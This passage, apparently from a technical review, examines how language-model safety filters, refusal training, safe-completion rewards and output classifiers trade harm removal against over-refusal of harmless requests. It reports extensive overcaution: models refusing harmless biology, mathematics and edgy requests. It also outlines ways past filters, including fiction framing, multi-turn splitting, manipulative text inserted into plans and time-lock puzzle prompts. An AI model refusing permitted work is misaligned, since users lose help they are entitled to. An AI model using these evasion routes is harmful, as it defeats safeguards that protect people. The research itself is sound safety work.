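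Cutting a rare harmful tail from 1% to 0.1% reduces forward KL from the filtered distribution by only 0.009 nats, so minimizing it puts little pressure on the model to remove the last harmful answers. With reverse KL and β = 0.05, the same improvement reduces the divergence by 0.18 nats, enough to outweigh the loss of about 16% of the harmless answers. Reverse KL therefore enforces the rule but can sacrifice variety that forward KL protects.

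Kruszewski and colleagues point to GUARD as a possible solution, since it trains toward the filtered distribution and then rejects any output that still fails the check. Safety then depends on the checker rather than the training objective. Lean checks proofs exactly, but a checker for harmful text passes some harmful outputs and rejects some harmless ones.

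## Telling harmful text from edgy but harmless text

No program can settle whether a text is harmful the way the proof checker Lean can settle whether a proof is correct. A murder scene in a novel, a dark joke, a nurse's question about overdoses or a virologist's question about a dangerous virus can all be harmless yet closely resemble harmful text. A filter that can tell such text from harmful text can remove the harm without reducing the variety of harmless text. If the filter can't fully separate them, making it catch more harmful text will also make it remove more harmless text.

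### A filter that looks accurate

Suppose a model writes a million answers, of which 1,000 are harmful and 20,000 are edgy but harmless. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 4,000 harmless ones, all of them edgy.

| | Answers | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Edgy but harmless | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Other harmless | 979,000 | 0 | 0% |
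| All | 1,000,000 | 4,950 | 0.5% |

About four in five flagged answers are harmless, because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1 and even a low error rate on them produces many false flags. The filter cuts harmful answers from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000, but it also removes a fifth of the edgy answers.

Overall, the filter passes 99.6% of harmless answers, and the KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.005 nats. But a crime novelist whose requests all fall in the edgy region loses one answer in five. If the false flags were concentrated on a quarter of that region, that quarter would lose 80% of its answers.

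The classifier's score also depends on which harmless text the test includes. Youden's J is the share of harmful items flagged minus the share of harmless items flagged, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. This classifier scores 0.95 against all harmless answers but 0.75 against the edgy ones. A useful test therefore needs harmless examples close to the boundary with harmful text.

### Requests that only look dangerous

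Researchers test for over-refusal with harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The best-known test is XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) uses its 250 safe prompts to measure over-refusal and its 200 unsafe contrasts to check that a model still refuses harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a much larger test, OR-Bench, as 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories, with a hard subset and a set of toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

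These sets reveal losses that ordinary tests miss. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defenses for diffusion language models, which write an answer by refining all of it over several passes. With two of the defenses, models refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding questions on average. On XSTest, where the undefended model refused 12% of the time, the same defenses raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points.

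Current models answer nearly all the prompts in the older sets, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), but false alarms still occur. The study tested several models on 7,664 prompts from public datasets. A classifier in front of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stopped 794 of them, including 517 that the datasets' creators had labeled harmless, and the model itself refused another 790.

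The measured refusal rate also depends on how researchers detect a refusal. Searching for typical refusal phrases gave a rate of 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, while judges who considered the whole reply put it at 21%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search missed some refusals, giving a rate of 7% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

Some refusals depend more on a prompt's wording than on its content. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. On one task, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure outcome did, although the order of the options has nothing to do with harm.

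### Matched requests in biology

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested the boundary more directly by keeping the task the same and changing its target. Each of their 47 sets has three versions of one protein-design request. In one set, the model must design a protein that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin on a US government control list. The table gives refusal rates for six of the 19 models they tested in May 2026, with Youden's J for the harmless and dual-use versions.

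| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 92% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 97% | 95% | 0.04 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.01 |

Refusals of harmless requests more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, while refusals of dual-use requests were already at 100%. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything and Mistral Large 3 refused almost nothing, so neither usefully separated the two kinds of request.

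"Dual-use" here describes the target of the requested protein. A protein that binds a toxin is usually a step toward a treatment, so refusing every dual-use request is not the same as catching all harm. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that sought to make something more harmful and had no defensive or medical purpose. Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and all four Claude models refused every attempt. Grok refused only 3% of the harmless requests, which shows that a model can separate harmful from harmless requests well in this field.

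How often the four Claude models refused also depended on the type of task. They refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein, but 84% of requests to design a harmless enzyme and every request to make a harmless protein more stable.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 prompts that 15 specialists wrote by hand. Models should refuse 398 of these prompts from the general public and answer the other 144, many of which are about basic or widely known facts on risky subjects. Most of the models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused 96% of the risky prompts but answered only 76% of the harmless ones. Its wrong refusals were concentrated in the subjects closest to the boundary, as the false flags are in the worked example.

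Stricter safeguards did not always make a model answer fewer harmless prompts. Google changed the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro between May and July 2026, and its refusals of risky prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two points. Gemini still refused far fewer risky prompts than Sonnet 4.6, so this doesn't show that it could refuse the remaining ones with as little effect on harmless prompts.

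Questions about routine laboratory work seem far enough from the boundary between harmful and harmless text that models seldom refuse them. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 attempts at questions about laboratory protocols, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7%. Software questions seem more likely to be refused. In *GlobeBench* (2026), where models predict how a simulated environment will respond, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 code items and 11 of 334 game items, nearly always citing rules on cyberattacks.

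### Screening 844 protein sequences

*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested three Claude models as the filter by asking each to classify 844 protein sequences as hazardous or not. The set contained 482 toxins that stood in for more dangerous agents and 362 harmless sequences. The models often declined to classify a sequence.

| Model | Declined, toxins | Declined, harmless | Toxins flagged, of those judged | Toxins declined or flagged | Harmless declined or flagged |
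|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% | 2% | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% | 28% | 83% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

Opus 4.8 declined toxins 11.5 times as often as harmless sequences, so its refusals are evidence of hazard, but they are a poor substitute for a judgment. Sonnet 5 gave a verdict on 83 toxins and called 81 of them safe. Haiku 4.5 judged every toxin safe, often describing them as defensins, a family of antimicrobial proteins. Many of the toxins do fold into the same shape as defensins, so the model identified the shape correctly but was wrong about what the proteins do.

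A small classifier built on a protein language model separated the two groups much better, so the sequences contain enough information to tell most of the toxins from the harmless proteins. At the same 8% false-flag rate as Opus 4.8, it caught 99% of the toxins, compared with 83% for Opus. At a 1.1% false-flag rate, it caught 72%, but the uncertainty range is 43% to 89% because there were so few harmless sequences to set the threshold.

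The base-rate problem would affect even that classifier. If one submitted sequence in a thousand were a toxin, about 94% of the sequences it flagged at the 1.1% setting would be harmless.

### Dialect, slurs and fiction

Dialect can help test whether a score depends on meaning or form, because a translation can change the form and keep the meaning. The 2021 detoxification studies found that toxicity classifiers were biased against African-American English. Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models for a similar bias in *Rejected Dialects* (2025). They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rule-based programs to translate them into African American Language, the term they prefer.

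After translation into African American Language, all 17 reward models picked the better answer less often. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one safety-related case, a prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher when the request was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the same request was in African American Language.

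All 17 reward models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals. But on 2,365 pairs of texts with both versions written by people, six models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American Language and two showed no significant difference. Part of the penalty may therefore be for stilted machine translation. The human-written texts were not answers to prompts, so they could not be used to test whether stilted translation also caused the drop in accuracy.

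A biased reward model has broader effects than a false flag because it can shift the style of every answer that preference training produces, including answers nobody would call unsafe. Mire and colleagues found that the reward models favored mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. Dhingra describes the underlying conflict between safety work, which rewards uniform output, and work on fair representation, which treats that uniformity as erasure.

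Mire and colleagues did not test reclaimed slurs, fiction or dark humor, which are harder to judge because they can use the same words as real abuse. Some developers now train on harmless examples of this kind. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a training set with 18 types of harmless prompts that look dangerous, including fictional violence, satire and terms that sound alarming only to people outside the culture that uses them.

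Fiction can also disguise harmful text. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) gives the example of a request for a thriller scene in which a hacker explains a server attack in full technical detail. The instructions would work just as well outside the novel. A filter can handle this case by checking whether a reader could follow the passage as instructions, which would still allow most violent scenes. That test doesn't help with slurs, because the same word may be abusive from one speaker and affectionate from another.

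### When people disagree about the label

People disagree about where the boundary between harmful and merely edgy text lies, which is one argument that it can't be found. Welbl and colleagues' toxicity raters, for instance, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.49.

Judges agree far more on what a model did than on which requests deserve refusal. Weidener and colleagues used three language models to classify how far each reply complied, and their agreement, measured by alpha, averaged 0.89. Marshall and colleagues' three graders agreed on about 96% of replies. High agreement in a refusal benchmark is therefore not evidence of agreement about which requests a model should refuse. Marshall and colleagues included a prompt only when their reviewers reached consensus on it, which probably left out many of the hardest cases.

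Developers can reply that a filter only needs to remove text that nearly everyone calls harmful. Suppose each rater independently flags a harmful text with probability 0.95 and an edgy one with probability 0.3. With one rater, the filter removes 30% of edgy text. If it removes text only when at least four of five raters flag it, it removes about 3% of edgy text and still catches 98% of harmful text.

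Relying on agreement among raters works when they make independent mistakes. If five raters all misread the same dialect, they will agree on the wrong label, and adding more raters like them won't help. Requiring strict agreement also leaves up text that only the targeted group recognizes as abuse.

### When it depends on who asks

Another argument is that the same text can be harmless to one reader and dangerous in the hands of another. Virus-handling methods, for example, are everyday knowledge in a vaccine laboratory. A filter whose only input is the text must apply the same rule to both readers, however accurate it is.

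The usual response is to give the filter more information. Marshall and colleagues propose that models answer ordinary biology questions for everyone, give dual-use material only to verified researchers, and refuse the highest-risk material to nearly everyone. This shifts the decision from the text to the person asking. It also improves the base rate, since attackers are presumably rarer among verified researchers than among the general public.

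A stated purpose is much weaker evidence than a verified identity, because anyone can claim any purpose. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues tested two open-weight models as judges of genome-editing plans, inserting text into the plans to manipulate the models. Each model switched from blocking a plan to allowing it in 8 of 12 trials, though none of 22 attempts worked on one leading commercial model. The team's own screening program ignores all free text and reads only the structured plan. Verified users can get a flagged plan after review, but no level of access unlocks a plan the program has refused.

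Verification works well for laboratories, which have institutions to vouch for them, but poorly for novelists and comedians. There is no license for writing dark humor, and most people would not want to identify themselves to get a joke from a model.

### When harmless parts add up

Harm can also come from a series of answers that are each acceptable. Dutt and colleagues describe a user who asks about common website weaknesses for a security report, then about one type of attack, then for working attack code. A filter that judges each message alone may detect little harm until the last request, and a more careful user could stop before that request and assemble the code elsewhere. Blocking all of these answers would also block much ordinary teaching material.

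When a user splits a harmful plan across several requests, the solution is to filter the whole conversation. This blocks only a particular sequence of answers, so it barely changes the probability of each answer in other conversations. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues built a monitor that combines a user's successive genome-editing requests and looks for such plans. It caught all 120 split plans in their test. It raised no false alarms on matched harmless plans in the main run, but in some repeats its false alarm rate was 1 in 60 for one type of plan. The researchers had designed the attacks to exercise the two patterns the monitor looks for, so the result shows that the mechanism works but doesn't show that it would stop an inventive attacker. A user could also keep the pieces apart by using several accounts or several companies' models.

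### What theory says about filters

Some researchers argue that no computationally efficient filter can remove all harmful outputs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a version of this for filters that read prompts. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a coded message that takes little computation to create but a large, fixed amount to open.

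Writers and models choose among many possible wordings, and those choices can carry hidden information. An attacker can encode a harmful request as a puzzle that looks like random numbers, then use those numbers to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle, reads the request and answers it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one and could block the attack only by blocking innocent prompts too.

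The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter has much less computing power than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a harmful one. It also assumes a model that recognizes and solves such puzzles. Ball and colleagues build this model for the proof and concede that it may be contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a 2016 attack in which attackers stole over $60 million through a software flaw once thought theoretical. A second theorem covers filters that read outputs, including filters with more computing power than the model. It shows that if harm is hard to detect from the text, some model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from a harmless model's.

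Dutt and colleagues argue that some probability of a harmful answer always remains, even after preference training and filtering. They reason that training lowers this probability but never makes it exactly zero, and that a filter with a limited number of model queries per prompt still has to choose one of the model's answers. They give proof sketches instead of full proofs.

How many of a model's answers are harmful matters more than whether any are. Suppose 1% of its answers to a prompt are harmful, and a filter that detects harm perfectly must return one of four sampled answers. The filter fails only when all four are harmful, which happens once in 100 million requests. If an attacker finds a prompt on which 90% of answers are harmful, it fails 66% of the time. These failures occur only because the filter has to return something the model wrote. A system that can return a fixed refusal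 instead avoids them, and is limited only by how well it detects harm.

Dutt and colleagues also tested filters that chose among the answers to up to 64 queries to a model. On Nemotron-3-Super, a large Nvidia model, the best filter cut the harmful share from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. On the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the share fell from 42% to 26%. If every prompt carried the same 24% risk and the filter recognized harm perfectly, 16 queries would have cut the share to almost zero. The remaining harm must therefore come from prompts that nearly always draw a harmful answer, or from harmful answers that the filter's score misses.

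Their prompts were adversarial, and they labeled harm mostly by keywords and signs of compliance. Some of the remaining "harmful" answers may therefore be edgy but harmless, such as a security lesson that names an attack. They state that their results do not prove alignment impossible or existing systems unsafe, and that the rates they measured are not firm lower limits for other systems.

Neither argument includes an estimate of how much harmless text a filter removes in ordinary use. Both concern harm that someone works to elicit or that a filter cannot recognize, while a novelist asking for a murder scene has no reason to disguise the request.

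## Refusals trained into the model, and safe completions

A system that recognizes a harmful request still has to reply to the user. Many developers train the model itself to decline, usually in a sentence or two. A classifier outside the model can return the same refusal, but refusal training changes the weights that also produce the model's harmless answers.

### Why one reply takes all the probability

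In its simplest form, refusal training is supervised fine-tuning on two sets of examples. One pairs harmful prompts with refusals, and the other pairs harmless prompts with ordinary answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* gives the combined loss, which for a model q is

loss = −α Σ ln q(refusal | harmful prompt) − (1 − α) Σ ln q(answer | harmless prompt)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get. Developers can also use preference pairs in which a refusal beats a harmful answer, or reinforcement learning with a rule that checks whether the answer is harmful.

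In *Cannot or Should Not?*, Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) labeled over 8,600 examples from public training sets because most of the training data for commercial models is proprietary. They count a reply as a refusal if it declines any part of the request, and their 16 categories include refusals of tasks the model can't do and tasks it shouldn't do.

The first sum in the loss is lowest when the written refusal has all the probability. Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are harmful. The other 10% are acceptable, and either explain the danger or answer a safer version of the question. Filtering would keep only that 10% and scale it up, which moves the distribution by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Now suppose the stock refusal originally had a probability of 0.1%. A model that always gives it has moved by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The extra 4.6 nats come from discarding the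 other acceptable replies.

Few people would mind if a model always used the same words to refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The loss of variety matters more to someone with a legitimate reason for asking, who could have used one of the discarded replies, and it matters most when the model starts giving the same refusal to other prompts.

### How a fixed opening spreads

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful prompts with safe replies, and varied only the form of the replies. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest's safe prompts, which only look dangerous, and on a set of malicious instructions.

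| Replies to harmful prompts in training | Safe prompts answered | Malicious prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusals, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 5% |

The fixed thank-you has nothing to do with safety but did nearly as much damage as the refusal, so the repeated opening seems to cause much of the problem. Models trained with the stock refusal also had lower entropy at the first token, on harmful prompts and on safe prompts that resembled them. Varying the refusal helped, but removing it helped more.

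Dropping the refusal slightly raised compliance with malicious instructions. But on four tests of disguised harmful requests, the model trained on reasons alone did about as well as the one trained on both the refusal and the reasons, with 20% and 21% harmful replies.

Kim and Kim also added the stock refusal only to training replies whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance on 50 harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%. Other words had similar effects, which supports the explanation that models learn to refuse based on superficial cues. But the effect sometimes extended beyond the chosen word. Compliance on questions about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusals were attached to a different word.

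*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* traces the spread of refusals to harmless parts of harmful prompts. A request for help making a fake testimonial video includes "can you help me" and "create a video", and training ties those phrases to refusal too. To test this, the study had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep the rest. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these harmless rewrites before safety training, 71% after training with α = 0.2, and all of them after training with α = 1. It refused fewer of the looser paraphrases, 45% with α = 0.2.

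The same study measured refusals on several sets of harmless prompts. In the results below, the harmless training examples came either from Alpaca, a set of about 22,000 ordinary instructions ("general"), or from 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful prompts ("matched").

| Prompts refused | Before | Fine-tuning, general | Fine-tuning, matched | Reinforcement learning, general | Reinforcement learning, matched |
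|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary chat | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Hard look-alikes | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmful prompts answered | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

Refusing 96% of arithmetic problems is an extreme result. A Qwen model trained the same way refused 30%, and Kim and Kim's Llama models, also trained partly on Alpaca, still solved about 56% of the same problems. The study also detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can overcount them. The comparison between columns is still informative, because reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward hardly affected mathematics or chat, whereas imitating a written refusal affected everything. In theory, a yes/no reward approximates a filter, while imitation trains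 the model to produce one particular text.

Matched examples reduced the damage but also reduced safety, and most refusal rates still stayed above their starting point. With reinforcement learning, using the matched data raised the share of harmful prompts that got through in one set from 0.3% to 9.7%.

### Answers that remain inside the model

Refusal training seems to hide answers more than erase them. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models 864 survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Instruction-tuned models declined to answer 23.9% of the time on 29 sensitive questions, such as those on gender equality or religious tolerance, and 12.4% of the time on harmless ones, such as how important family is.

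OLMo 3 32B refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The answers it did give scored 0.60, 0.67 and 0.67 out of 1 for accuracy against the real survey at the same stages.

When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues read the probabilities it gave to the survey's answer options. Averaged over the sensitive questions, these probabilities were slightly closer to the human responses than the answers models gave freely, at 0.718 against 0.690. The difference disappeared on a broader set of 222 questions, so the hidden answers may not be better in general. Earlier research had linked one direction in the model's internal states to refusal, and suppressing it led the model to give the hidden answers, which shows that they do exist.

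The effect is also avoidable. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones, and it had the study's highest accuracy on the sensitive ones.

### Loss of reasoning ability

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They trained one, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions in two ways. One dataset paired every question with the same short line of reasoning and an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning about each question.

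| | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short stock refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on stock refusals nearly eliminated the harm but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to cut its thinking short on every subject. Training on SafeChain preserved most of the reasoning ability but removed only half of the harm.

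Huang, Hu and colleagues used no harmless examples in their safety stage, which corresponds to α = 1 in the loss above, so their description of the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable is too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that such losses of ability depend on how researchers train and test models, and recommends measuring safety and ability together instead of assuming that safety reduces ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of ability by training on prompts of moderate difficulty with rewards that a program can check.

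Refusal rates and test scores miss a milder change, in which the model still answers but adds warnings or leaves things out. Kim and Kim's judge counted partial and overly cautious replies as failures to comply, so their figures combine hedging with outright refusal, even though a user loses less from an added warning than from getting no answer.

### From judging the request to judging the output

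In August 2025, OpenAI described a different approach, which it had used to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, start from the problem that refusal training teaches a model to decide mainly by how harmful the request looks. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained with refusals, for the electrical details needed to set off fireworks from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

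In safe-completion training, the test is instead whether the reply would do harm. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user wanted advice for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to it. A model may describe in general terms how car thieves operate but may not give usable instructions. But if a user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should decline to give even information that the policy otherwise allows.

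Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model reads the prompt together with the relevant policy and chooses among a direct answer, a partial answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. A judge model discards unsafe results, and the model in training learns to produce the rest without seeing the policy. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

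r = h × s

Here s is a safety score from 0 (severe violation) to 1 (full compliance with the policy), and h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A reply can score high on h by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests, for example by suggesting a lawful alternative.

Because the reward multiplies helpfulness (h) by safety (s), a useless refusal gets almost no reward, just like a dangerous answer. The reward therefore discourages harm strongly only when some safe reply would score well. Most prompts have such a reply because good alternatives count as helpful. Multiplication also lets a gain in one score make up for a small loss in the other. A fully helpful reply with a minor violation (s = 0.8) gets a reward of 0.8, more than a fully safe reply with h = 0.7.

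### What changed in the comparisons

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated replies to 2,000 real prompts about illegal activity. They could rate two replies as equally helpful, so the shares in the last column don't add up to 100%.

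| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. In the matched comparison, reviewers rated a third fewer replies as clearly unsafe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, an automated grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

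On a wider set of about 9,000 prompts, the matched model with safe completions was safer on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and about as safe on the rest, except that it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to mild violations, which would fit a reward that lets the model trade a little safety for helpfulness.

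The helpfulness gain on malicious prompts, more than one point on a four-point scale, is less impressive than it looks because the scale by definition gave bare refusals the lowest grade and gave credit for alternatives, which the training also rewarded. The reviewers' preferences are better evidence because the reviewers had no such rubric.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, adds that models trained this way are more conservative about risky content even when they comply. GPT-5 may therefore give less detail on a borderline request that o3 would have answered in full. That is intended when the detail is dangerous, but otherwise it is a loss.

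### Removal, sharpening or both

The reward combines a safety score, which removes the tail of unsafe replies, with a helpfulness score, which ranks the safe replies that are left. Suppose a dual-use prompt has five kinds of reply with the scores below, and training reaches the tilted optimum with a KL penalty of β = 0.1.

| Reply | s × h | Reference model | Filtered | Stock refusal training | Safe-completion reward |
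|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 × 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.06% |
| General overview | 1 × 0.8 | 25% | 50% | 0% | 92.2% |
| Where to get expert help | 1 × 0.6 | 15% | 30% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Warning only | 1 × 0.3 | 8% | 16% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Stock refusal | 1 × 0 | 2% | 4% | 100% | 0.002% |

Filtering leaves the odds of an overview over a referral at 1.7:1, while the graded reward raises them to 12:1. Measured by entropy, the filtered distribution is as varied as 3.1 equally likely replies, compared with 1.3 for safe completions and exactly one for refusal training. Safe completions therefore keep more variety than refusals and much less than a filter, but most users would prefer the reply they favor.

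If every reply to a harmless question is safe, s is always 1 and the reward is just h. On those prompts, safe-completion training is ordinary preference optimization, with the same tendency to sharpen the distribution. Yuan and colleagues applied the reward only to safety-related prompts, which limits its direct effect on other prompts.

Safe completions could also replace the stock refusal sentence with a stock format. In its reply to the fireworks question, GPT-5 declines, lists places to look, and offers two things it can still do. The same outline would fit almost any borderline request. Yuan and colleagues sampled four replies to each prompt but graded each one separately, so their results don't show how much the four differed.

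### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI kept the approach in later models. The *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely unchanged. By September 2026, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used "safe completion rate" as the main measure on difficult prompts and applied the idea to agents' actions as well as text. This rate measures only whether replies comply with policy, so a bare refusal would pass. OpenAI therefore also plots it against helpfulness on legitimate requests, and reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both. It adds that Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or attach "unnecessarily judgmental caveats", so OpenAI at least treats hedging as a fault to measure.

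Models still refuse some requests. OpenAI reports that, on a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra declined 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 59%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can also apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as high risk, so safeguards again consider who is asking as well as what the model outputs.

### Rewriting the refused request

*ALTSTEER* (2026) replaces bare refusals without a reward model like OpenAI's. It does not change the model's decision to refuse, but adjusts the model's internal states as it writes so that the refusal includes an explanation and alternatives.

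In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) go further and assume that the user may have had a legitimate need. The model first rewrites a sensitive prompt to keep that need and drop the harmful part, following guidelines based on John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restriction. It then revises its original reply to answer the rewritten prompt. A judge model keeps the revisions that are more helpful than the original replies, and the first model is trained on those, paired with the original prompts.

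After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave a more helpful reply than before in 89.7% of cases and a less helpful one in 9.1%. With training on revisions by a much larger model, the figures were 83.4% and 16.3%. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model's own replies suit its style and are easier to learn. *Safety Tax* reports a similar result, where training a DeepSeek model on safety data with reasoning written by a related DeepSeek model lowered its score on a science test by only one point, but also reduced harm only a little.

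The gains depended heavily on how harmful the original prompt was. The next table averages over seven models.

| Prompt | Revised reply more helpful | Original more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 31.9% | 32.0% |
| Mildly sensitive | 36.3% | 38.8% |
| Moderately harmful | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Highly harmful | 63.4% | 21.4% |

Reframing helps where the model used to refuse. Where it already answered well, the revisions were no better or slightly worse, and on prompts about fairness and discrimination the originals came out eight points ahead, partly because the revisions were more abstract. Two Mistral models gained nothing from the training. Asked about building a network of hijacked devices, one trained Mistral model declined and vaguely offered help with security, whereas the original had declined and named specific courses and practice sites.

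For every model, the judge rated the revised and original replies equally safe in more than 90% of cases. However, Manoranjan and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts have no innocent reading, and they tested mostly single requests, where a user cannot press for the missing detail. To protect harmless answers, a developer could reframe only the prompts that the model currently refuses, because the table shows no benefit from revising the rest.

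## Output classifiers around a model: Claude Fable 5

Refusal training and safe completions both change the model's weights, so their mistakes can spread to harmless answers on other subjects. A company that runs a model on its own servers can instead leave the weights unchanged and place an output classifier between the model and the user to block or replace harmful answers. In June 2026 Anthropic relied on this approach to release its strongest model to the public as Claude Fable 5.

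### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic calls its design constitutional classifiers. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a constitution, here a list of plain-language rules that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. (Anthropic also uses the word for its statement of Claude's values, a different document.) In the chemical weapons example, the restricted categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

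A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers, and another model discards accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues translate and paraphrase these examples so that the classifier trains on the same content in many forms. They also add harmless requests and answers from contractors. They found the list of permitted content essential for limiting over-refusal, probably because it produces harmless examples close to the boundary with harmful content. Matched harmless examples similarly reduced the spread of trained-in refusals.

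One classifier scores the request and another scores the answer. The answer classifier is a fine-tuned language model with an extra output that estimates, after every token, the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Its training loss is

loss = λ × (next-token loss) − Σ ln P(correct label | first t tokens)

The sum runs over every position t in the answer. The next-token term is the ordinary language-model loss, which Sharma and colleagues keep, with weight λ, to stabilize training. When the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, which a check on the finished text would not allow.

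Scoring every token also gives a long answer more chances to trigger a false flag. If a harmless technical answer has a 0.5% chance of a false flag in every 100 tokens, a 300-token answer passes 98.5% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer only 78% of the time. Near the classifier's decision boundary, this can make short answers more common relative to long ones even when both are harmless.

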